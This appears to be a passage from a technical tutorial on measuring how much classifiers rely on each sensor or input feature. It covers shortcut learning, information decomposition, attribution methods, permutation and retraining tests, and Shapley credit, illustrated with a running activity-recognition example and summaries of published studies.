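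A network may also use inputs unequally when they are equally predictive and have the same scale. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained networks on images with several equally valid cues and found that the networks still tended to use some cues before others, such as colour before orientation. Its explanation is that many more settings of a network's weights correspond to simple cues than to complicated ones.

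Watching what a network learns first can miss some shortcuts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) tested a measure of availability on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The network learned one shortcut faster than the true label, and the measure detected it. The network learned a second shortcut more slowly at first, and the measure did not detect it, even though this shortcut affected the network's predictions on test images.

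### Dividing the information between spurious and core channels

Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, describe overlap and combination in bits. Let T be a suspected spurious feature and F the core features. The decomposition is

I(Y;T,F) = Uni(Y:T|F) + Uni(Y:F|T) + Red(Y:T,F) + Syn(Y:T,F).

Unique information (Uni) about Y is present in only one of T and F, redundant information (Red) is present in both, and synergistic information (Syn) is available only from the two together. Halder and colleagues calculate unique information as the minimum of I(Y;T|F) over all joint distributions that preserve the relations between Y and T and between Y and F. The other terms follow because I(Y;T) = Uni(Y:T|F) + Red(Y:T,F).

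The accelerometer and the vibration reference together provide 0.95 bits of information. The reference sensor provides none on its own, so its unique and redundant information are both zero. The accelerometer provides 0.49 bits of unique information, and the remaining 0.46 bits are synergy.

Halder and colleagues propose measuring how spurious a dataset is by the unique information in the spurious feature. This is zero exactly when adding randomness to the core features could reproduce the spurious feature's relation to the label. They found that in Waterbirds, the background had more unique information than the bird. Giving rare combinations of bird and background more weight greatly reduced the background's unique information. When they mixed the backgrounds to different degrees, accuracy on the worst-classified group of images tended to be higher when unique information was lower.

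In the running example, however, temperature has no unique information when the core features are the accelerometer and the vibration reference. Together, those two channels identify the activity with 98.7% accuracy, and randomly reversing some of the resulting predictions would produce a signal that is right 90% of the time, just like temperature. The full breakdown is 0.53 bits of redundancy, 0.42 bits unique to the core channels and 0.02 bits of synergy. By this measure the dataset isn't spurious, yet the best classifier still uses temperature and loses accuracy when the room no longer matches the activity.

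The measure does respond in the more dangerous case, where the accelerometer is the only core channel. The accelerometer can reach only 84% accuracy, so it can't substitute for temperature. Temperature then has at least 0.04 bits of unique information, the difference between the two channels' mutual information with the label. But the calculation can't identify spurious channels, because someone has to label each channel as spurious or core beforehand.

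### Checking channels that score high on both

High relevance and high reliance can mean that the classifier has found a spurious correlation. For example, temperature ranks first on all three scores for the earlier device with stronger vibration and no vibration reference. The classifier's accuracy is almost 99% when temperature matches the label, but 20% in the 10% of windows where it doesn't. Calculating accuracy separately for these two groups reveals the problem without new recordings, provided that someone suspects temperature and has enough windows where it doesn't match the label.

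Testing on randomly chosen windows wouldn't reveal it, because the test windows would come from the same rooms as the training windows. It is better to hold out whole groups of recordings, and the choice of group depends on the suspected cause:

- **Sessions:** slow drift, the weather or the way someone attached a sensor that day.
- **People:** habits or body features that happen to go with an activity. For example, one volunteer may have done most of the cycling while wearing the wrist unit upside down.
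- **Devices:** offsets and differences in calibration.
- **Sites:** room temperature, flooring, background noise or electrical interference.

Holding out sessions won't expose a spurious correlation if every session of an activity took place in the same room. A drop in accuracy on held-out groups doesn't prove that a correlation was spurious, since people may walk differently. The evidence is stronger if a classifier trained without the suspected channel does better on those groups.

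Recalculating mutual information within each group is another useful check, and it requires no classifier. If the thermometer in the running example reflects only the room, its reading is constant within a room and carries 0 bits there. The accelerometer still carries 0.21 bits on average, out of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty that remain once the room is known. This check is safest when each group contains many windows of every activity, because estimates from small groups have a larger upward bias.

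If each group contains only one activity, every channel scores zero, because the group determines the label. Data like Villemure and colleagues' training recordings, with one site per terrain, can't separate the effect of the terrain from that of the site. More windows from the same sites wouldn't help. The experimenters would need to record several terrains at one site, or each terrain at several sites.

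A correlation can be useful even if the channel doesn't cause the label. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a genetic condition that causes both behavioural symptoms and visible changes in medical images. A classifier could safely use the images to predict a diagnosis based on the symptoms, as long as both effects of the condition are stable. The temperature correlation is a problem because it depends on where the experimenters happened to record each activity.

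### Can attribution scores detect a learned shortcut?

Clark and colleagues tested this by planting a shortcut in photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. In one version, they put a translucent watermark in a fixed position on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. In a balanced version, half of the images in each class had the watermark, and in a third version none did. They trained networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights.

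They measured performance with AUROC, another name for the AUC explained earlier:

| Training images | Tested with 80% of dogs and 20% of cats marked | Tested with 50% of each marked | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs and 20% of cats marked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50% of each marked | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the first group of networks had learned to use the watermark as a sign of a dog, while the networks trained on balanced data had not. If attribution scores can detect shortcuts, they should be clearly higher in the watermark area for the first group.

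Clark and colleagues divided the average attribution in that area by the average for the whole image. They used integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, Deconvolution and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. For all five methods, the ratio was typically about 2 when a test image had a watermark and about 1 when it didn't, whichever data the network had been trained on.

Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (measured by R-squared). In a comparison of the first two groups of networks, whether the watermark had been linked to the class during training explained only 2% to 3%. Including the networks trained without watermarks raised the share explained by training to between 8% and 31%, but those networks gave watermarks the most attribution even though they could not have learned the shortcut.

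A simple edge-detection filter, with no trained network, also highlighted the watermarks. The scores also depended on how the images were encoded. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with low numbers for bright pixels and high numbers for dark ones, which left the visible images and the networks' performance essentially the same. With three of the five methods, including integrated gradients, adding a bright watermark now generally lowered the attribution there. The thermometer's offset had a similar effect on integrated gradients in the running example.

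A second experiment gave much the same result, with the brightness of the whole image as the shortcut for telling animals from vehicles. AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when the link between brightness and class disappeared. Four of the five methods gave brightness more attribution in brighter images, regardless of the training data.

The study is strong evidence against using these five methods to find shortcuts in image classifiers, but weaker evidence that they mismeasure reliance in general. A network trained on balanced data may need to respond to the watermark to subtract it from the animal behind it, and a watermark may disrupt the output of a network trained on images without watermarks. Both networks could depend on those pixels without using them as evidence for "dog".

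The test did not include plain gradients, which don't multiply by the input, so the result for reversed brightness may not apply to them. All the networks were convolutional image classifiers, and the scores covered an area of pixels rather than a sensor channel. One could easily repeat the test with sensors by adding an artificial channel that is linked to the activity in one training set and unrelated to it in another.

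### Comparing the ranking with that of a shortcut classifier

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, got more encouraging results with a method called OSCAR. It compares attribution rankings from three networks:

- the network under test, which may have learned a shortcut
- a baseline network with the same task but more balanced training data
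- a network trained to predict the suspected shortcut itself, such as a person's sex

OSCAR divides each image into regions, ranks the regions by average attribution and takes each region's median rank over all test images. It then fits two straight lines to predict the tested network's ranks and the shortcut network's ranks from the baseline's. The partial correlation is the correlation between the residuals of these two fits. If it is high, the tested network and the shortcut network favour the same regions in a way that the ordinary task doesn't explain.

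One test used photographs of faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut. Of 10,000 training images, only 25 showed blond men and 25 showed women who weren't blond. The partial correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97, depending on the network and the regions. In chest X-rays, where sex was the shortcut for fluid around the lungs, the correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92. As Achara and colleagues added more images that broke the pattern, the correlations fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces. The correlations were stable across random seeds.

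Achara and colleagues also trained a probe to read gender from the internal activity of the face networks. For one type of network, the probe's AUC was 0.98 on the biased version and 0.97 on the balanced one. The two versions contained almost the same information about gender, although the biased one was much less accurate for its worst-classified group. As with the language models mentioned earlier, a probe's success in reading information from a network doesn't show that the network relies on that information.

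They then reduced the influence of the shortcut regions and increased that of the task-relevant regions. For the faces, accuracy in the worst group rose from 21% to 75% with one type of network and from 17% to 38% with another. For the X-rays, it rose from 26% to 30% with one and fell from 35% to 33% with the other.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Clark and colleagues. The planted correlation was much stronger, the main attribution method was Grad-CAM, and OSCAR compares the order of all the regions with a baseline, rather than using the score of one area. But OSCAR requires someone to name the suspected shortcut and enough data to train a balanced baseline.

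For sensors, the third network could predict the room, person or device, and channels could take the place of image regions. This wouldn't work for the running example, because fitting a line to only three channels leaves one degree of freedom, so the partial correlation is always 1 or −1, if it is defined at all. A body suit with dozens of channels would be more suitable. However, neighbouring sensors often have similar ranks, and OSCAR's significance test shuffles regions as if they were interchangeable, so it could overstate the evidence.

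## Shuffling and removing sensors to test a ranking

Two common tests of a sensor ranking measure different things. The first shuffles a channel's readings between windows without changing the trained classifier, and the drop in accuracy shows how much that classifier relies on the channel. The second removes the channel and trains a new classifier, so the drop in accuracy depends on how well the other channels can replace it.

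In the running example, the classifier 10A − 8B + 2.2T is right 99.3% of the time. Shuffling the vibration reference means that the term −8B no longer cancels the accelerometer's vibration and instead adds vibration from another window. The noise in 10A − 8B then has a variance of 10² × 1 + 8² × 1.25 = 180, or a standard deviation of 13.4 instead of 4.5. Accuracy falls to 80.8% overall, with 82% when temperature is correct and 72% when it isn't. A new classifier trained without the vibration reference reaches 93.0%, because training gives the noisy accelerometer less weight.

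| Channel | Accuracy after shuffling | Points lost | Accuracy after retraining without it | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer (A) | 54.0% | 45 | 90.0% | 9 |
| Vibration reference (B) | 80.8% | 18 | 93.0% | 6 |
| Temperature (T) | 97.8% | 1.5 | 98.7% | 0.6 |

Both tests give the order A, B, T, which matches the input gradients and contradicts mutual information. But the losses differ greatly between the tests, and real data can show an even wider gap. *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS–WISE photometric classification* (2026) describes a classifier of objects in the night sky. When the study shuffled the classifier's inputs, redshift, the stretching of light from distant objects, received 80% of the total importance. A classifier without redshift still had a macro-F1 of 0.954, compared with 0.983 with it.

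### Removing the sensor with the least mutual information

Suppose a team has room for only two sensors and follows the mutual-information ranking. It removes the vibration reference and trains a new classifier, which has log-odds 2A + 2.2T. Accuracy on the collected data falls by six percentage points to 93%, a loss the team may well accept.

In use, temperature matches the label only half the time. The new classifier is right 98% of the time when temperature matches and 46% of the time when it doesn't, so its accuracy is 72%. The classifier with all three channels is 98% accurate in use. Removing temperature instead would have given 98.7% accuracy both in the collected data and in use. Even the accelerometer alone would have reached 84% in use.

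Shuffling temperature in the new classifier would have revealed the danger, because it lowers performance by 21 points there, compared with 1.5 in the old classifier. A reliance ranking made before a sensor is removed can be badly out of date afterwards, so the team should repeat the test on each new classifier.

Accuracy is 72% after shuffling temperature, the same as in use, because shuffling breaks the link between temperature and label just as moving to new rooms does. But shuffling doesn't show which links will break in use. Shuffling the accelerometer lowers accuracy even more, although its link to the activity is genuine.

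### How to shuffle sensor data

Shuffling should exchange whole windows, taken from sessions that the classifier didn't see in training. Scrambling single readings would turn the steady rhythm of walking into jumps that no sensor produces, and the classifier might react to the jumps. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (2021) points out that swapping readings from different moments within a recording ignores its structure over time, and instead replaces a stretch of one recording with the same stretch from another.

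All channels of one physical sensor should be shuffled together, so that the three axes of an accelerometer still come from the same moment. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) defines a score based on shuffling all the features in a group jointly. This preserves the relations within the group and breaks only those with the label and the other features.

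The same method is useful for separate sensors with similar readings. In the example with two identical accelerometers, shuffling A′ alone lowers accuracy by 22 points when the classifier's weights are 5A + 5A′, but by only 0.4 points when they are 9A + A′. Shuffling the two accelerometers together lowers accuracy by 45 points in both cases. Retraining without one of them does not lower accuracy, and retraining without both lowers it by 9 points.

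The astronomy study found a similar effect in three measures of an object's size and shape. Their scores added up to 0.0007 when they were shuffled separately, but shuffling them together gave 0.0021. In the classifier without redshift, the joint score was 0.1422. Shuffling a group together therefore corrects the understatement within the group, but the group's score still depends on which other inputs the classifier has.

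The result of a single random shuffle depends partly on chance, so the test needs repeating, perhaps 20 to 100 times, with the average and spread reported for each sensor. More repeats don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few test sessions. Resampling whole sessions, as for mutual information, gives a better idea of that uncertainty.

Results should also be reported for each class. If 95% of windows show walking and 5% show falls, shuffling a channel will usually replace a fall window's data with data from walking. The classifier could then miss nearly every fall while overall accuracy drops by only about five points.

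### Channels that change the output without improving it

A classifier can also rely on a sensor even when shuffling that sensor doesn't lower accuracy. If someone shuffles temperature in data from the deployed device, where it is already unrelated to the label, accuracy stays at 97.8%, but the classifier changes its decision in about 2% of windows. The share of changed decisions is therefore worth reporting alongside the loss of accuracy.

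This distinction matters in *Air Quality Downscaling with Station-Guided Pseudo-Supervision*, in which Wang, Foti and colleagues (2026) trained a network to turn a coarse forecast of fine particles into a map of Europe at about one-kilometre resolution. The network's other inputs include buildings, population, land use, elevation, wind and satellite measurements of haze. They scored the input channels in three ways: by setting a channel to zero, by exchanging it between samples, and by taking the gradient of the network's error with respect to it.

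Zeroing and shuffling both ranked the coarse forecast and the building data highest. Population and the satellite measurements had slightly negative scores, meaning the predictions improved a little when those values were zeroed or shuffled. But most channels had substantial gradients. Wang and colleagues explain that a channel can strongly influence the output while adding only noise or repeated information.

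Zeroing and shuffling both alter the inputs of the same fixed network, so their agreement is weaker support than it may seem. Wang and colleagues call zeroing "ablation", but they didn't retrain the network, so the negative scores don't show that a network trained without satellite data would do as well. The comparison also covers only one region, and the network predicts a quantity instead of a class.

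### Zeros, averages and noise

Replacing a channel with zeros is simpler than shuffling it, and the 23-channel activity study did this. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues used training averages instead, which is equivalent if the channels have been centred. In the running example, the classifier loses 42 points when the accelerometer is zeroed, 11 for the vibration reference and 0.6 for temperature. These losses are smaller than with shuffling because a constant removes the channel's information without adding noise from another window.

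But zero isn't always a neutral value. For the earlier thermometer that reads 20 °C or 24 °C, a value of 0 °C makes the temperature term −24.2, so the classifier outputs −1 in almost every window. Accuracy falls to 50%, and temperature appears to be the most important sensor. Windows labelled −1 are still classified correctly, so all the errors are in the other class.

In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025), Baer, Grau and colleagues looked for such class differences in classifiers of single-channel time series, using four datasets, two kinds of network and five attribution methods. They replaced the time points of each series step by step, once starting with the highest-ranked and once with the lowest-ranked, and compared how fast the probability of the predicted class fell. The replacements included zeros, local averages, random noise and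 constants between −2 and 2.

Replacing moments with zeros or local averages often separated high-ranked from low-ranked moments best, but the results of the replacements that worked best overall often differed most between classes. Baer and colleagues suggest that networks learn to associate certain values with certain classes. If a network associates zero with one class, inserting zeros can strengthen its prediction of that class even when the replaced moments were important.

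In the same tests, integrated gradients did well, while plain gradients often did no better than a random order. The sound experiment by Shi and colleagues had favoured plain gradients, but it ranked channels rather than moments. The choice of replacement may matter here too, since inserting zeros may particularly suit integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

A channel can also be replaced with random noise that has the same mean and standard deviation, which avoids using a fixed value. In the example, doing this to temperature lowers the score by about 1.5 points, the same as shuffling. But noise drawn independently at each time step has no rhythm, so for most sensor signals a real window from the same channel is a more realistic replacement.

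### Impossible combinations

Shuffling can combine real readings in unrealistic ways. Two identical accelerometers always agree in the recorded data, but shuffling one makes them disagree in almost every window. For the classifier that uses 1,010A − 1,000A′, shuffling A reduces accuracy to 29%, well below guessing. Accuracy in such windows does not measure how well the classifier performs while both sensors work.

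Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy creates pregnant men, and the model has to make predictions for them without having seen any. Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the problem with simulated data in which ten features had known effects on the outcome. Five had equal effects, and two of these five had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger effect. Linear models kept the correct order.

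Distorting the ranking therefore required both correlation and a flexible model, whose output can vary a great deal in regions without training data. Hooker and Mentch found that the outputs of neural networks trained on the same kind of data differed from one another much more in those regions.

Conditional shuffling exchanges a channel's readings only between windows in which the other channels are similar. The new reading is then plausible given the rest of the window. For the vibration reference, this means choosing a window with nearly the same accelerometer and temperature readings. These are the losses in the running example, in percentage points:

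| Channel | Ordinary shuffling | Conditional shuffling | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer | 45 | 17 | 9 |
| Vibration reference | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| Temperature | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Conditional shuffling removes only the information that the other channels lack, so its results are closer to those of retraining. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that both methods aim to measure the same quantity. Their results can still differ, because a fixed classifier uses the replacement reading as if it were real, while a retrained one gets no reading from that channel. For linear regression with squared errors, Hooker and Mentch prove that the conditional score is about twice the loss from dropping the feature and refitting. The accuracies in the example happen to show a similar ratio.

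However, conditional shuffling can hide a classifier's reliance on a sensor. Like conditional mutual information, it gives each of two identical accelerometers a score of zero. Ordinary shuffling may be the more relevant test for someone worried about a broken sensor, especially if the fault delivers old or misrouted readings.

*TRIP* (2025) presents a statistical test for scores inflated by unrealistic combinations of feature values. In its simulations, correlated features scored much higher under ordinary shuffling than under conditional shuffling, while independent features scored about the same under both. A large gap between the two scores is a warning of inflation, but it can also occur because sensors carry overlapping information. For example, the accelerometer's scores of 45 and 17 differ partly because the temperature reading already suggests the activity.

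Finding similar windows is hard with many channels. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* points out that groups of "similar" cases must then be wide, which lets unrealistic combinations back in. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) avoids groups by converting each feature to a normal distribution, generating new values and converting them back. The new data follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between features, as the method assumes. This assumption is much less certain to hold for windows with hundreds of readings per channel.

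### Retraining and the ROAR test

Retraining avoids the problem because the new classifier learns from the same kind of input it is tested on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) use retraining to test attribution methods in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. In their test, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), they rank the pixels of every image, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with an average colour in both the training and test images, and train new networks from scratch. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly. They repeat the training five times for each setting and compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels.

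Replacing pixels at random shows why retraining matters. On ImageNet, a network classified 76.7% of intact images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when Hooker and colleagues replaced 90% of the pixels at random. A network trained on such images reached 63.5%, so most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar images rather than from missing information.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random in this test. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of the gradients did much better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages their squares, and VarGrad, which calculates their variance.

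For sensors, the equivalent test removes the top k channels from every window and compares the result with removing k random channels and with removing the k lowest-ranked. In the running example, removing the top channel by mutual information (temperature) leaves 98.7%, while removing the top channel by gradient (the accelerometer) leaves 90.0%. By this test, the gradient ranking is better.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one whose ranking is being tested, and that removing an input may have no effect if another contains the same information. ROAR can therefore reject a ranking that correctly shows which inputs the original network relies on. For example, if a network relies on temperature more than it needs to, its gradients may correctly rank temperature first, but a new network trained without temperature would lose almost no accuracy.

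Removing more and more inputs helps when some duplicate each other, because accuracy drops once the last copy is gone. Hooker and Mentch also recommend removing or shuffling pairs of inputs together before retraining. Shuffling a channel in the training data instead of deleting it keeps the network the same size.

### Retraining a four-legged robot

In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) used retraining to check a ranking from integrated gradients. Their simulated robot learned to trot, bound and get up after a fall. Its control network received nine types of feedback, totalling 64 values. Joint positions, body orientation, and the body's linear and angular velocity ranked highest, with about 80% of the total importance. Foot contact, joint torque and three other types shared the rest.

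Yu and colleagues then trained new networks using only highly ranked feedback. These networks performed at 94.7% of the original level for getting up, 99.1% for trotting and 93.7% for bounding, averaged over measures such as speed, heading and torque. Networks trained with only the five low-ranked types reached just 11.7% of the original forward speed for trotting and 5.9% for bounding. For getting up, the best result with low-ranked feedback was about as good as the original, but training succeeded much less often.

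These percentages do not come from a fully clean test of the top four feedback types. Only the bounding network received all four, while the trotting network received three and the getting-up network received two. The networks with selected feedback also started training from specially chosen poses instead of the random ones used for the originals, which may have made up for some missing information. The bounding and trotting networks also received a clock signal that marked the phase of each step. When Yu and colleagues included this signal in the ranking, it ranked above every type of feedback.

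The study is good evidence that the selected feedback is enough for these skills. However, it concerns control, where a robot's movements affect its next sensor readings, so a small error can grow over time. This doesn't happen when a classifier labels recorded windows.

### Dividing the credit between sensors

The losses from shuffling one channel at a time don't add up to the classifier's total advantage over guessing. In the running example they sum to 65 points, but the classifier is 49 points better than guessing. The accelerometer and the vibration reference are useful together, and shuffling either one removes their joint contribution, so the sum counts it twice.

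Shapley values divide the total accuracy lost when all channels are shuffled, without counting any of it twice. The calculation starts with every channel shuffled and restores them one by one. A channel's Shapley value is the average rise in accuracy when it is restored, taken over all possible orders. The accelerometer gets 36.5 points, the vibration reference 9.6 and temperature 3.1, which add up to the total apart from rounding. Restoring the vibration reference before the accelerometer doesn't raise accuracy, because there is no noise for it to cancel.

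Alavi and Williamson (2026) apply this in *MERIT* to a decoder that could help a hearing aid amplify the right voice. Sixteen people each listened to one of four simultaneous talkers, and the decoder had to identify which one. Its five input streams were brain signals from scalp electrodes (EEG), gaze, head motion, movement in a video of the scene, and a description of the part of the scene the person was looking at. Five streams have only 32 combinations of intact and shuffled, so they could calculate the credit exactly. Twenty streams would have more than a million.

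| Streams | Accuracy | Gain over shuffled streams (points) | EEG's credit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG only | 69.2% | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| All five | 81.7% | 54.4 | 22.2 |

The description of what the person was looking at got the most credit, 28.7 points. This matters in practice because people sometimes listen to someone without looking at them, and some people can't move their eyes or head freely. Shuffling all the streams together would have hidden the change because the total gain rose.

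Alavi and Williamson conclude that the decoder relies less on the brain when other streams are available. Shapley credit alone can't establish that, because it also falls when streams carry some of the same information. Suppose EEG alone adds 40 points, gaze alone adds 30 and both together add 50. EEG then adds 40 points without gaze and 20 with it, so its credit is the average, 30, even though the decoder could still gain 40 from EEG if gaze failed. Comparing the five-stream decoder's accuracy when only EEG is intact with the EEG-only decoder's accuracy would distinguish the two explanations.

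They shuffle the EEG recordings but keep each label with its original window and voices, because the voices are also inputs and their audio can reveal the correct label. An earlier type of decoder reached 50% accuracy with unaltered voices, twice the rate of guessing, but shuffling the EEG changed none of its decisions. Shuffling the labels would have reduced its accuracy to chance and hidden the fact that it didn't use the EEG.

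### When the tests disagree

A ranking can pass one of these tests and fail another even if both are carried out perfectly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight tests of whether an explanation describes a fixed model accurately. Some check whether the scores predict how the output changes, some check whether the output changes when the highlighted inputs are removed, and some check whether it stays the same when only those inputs are kept. The paper proves that three widely used tests, one of each kind, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

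For example, suppose an alarm's score is 0.7 times the higher of two sensor readings plus 0.3 times a third reading. If all three readings are 1, the score is 1. Removing the first sensor changes nothing, because the second replaces it, but removing the third lowers the score to 0.7, so this test ranks the third sensor as more important than the first. The test that keeps only one sensor reverses the order, because the first sensor alone gives a score of 0.7 and the third alone gives 0.3.

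Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements usually aren't measurement errors. The word "accurate" doesn't specify what an explanation is meant to show, so people have to decide that from its purpose. For the alarm, the removal test suits someone who is worried about a single sensor failing, and the other test suits someone who can afford only one sensor. Their analysis covers explanations of single predictions and excludes retraining, but the same choice arises for a sensor ranking. Choosing the test before seeing its results also prevents a team from picking whichever test favours the ranking it prefers.
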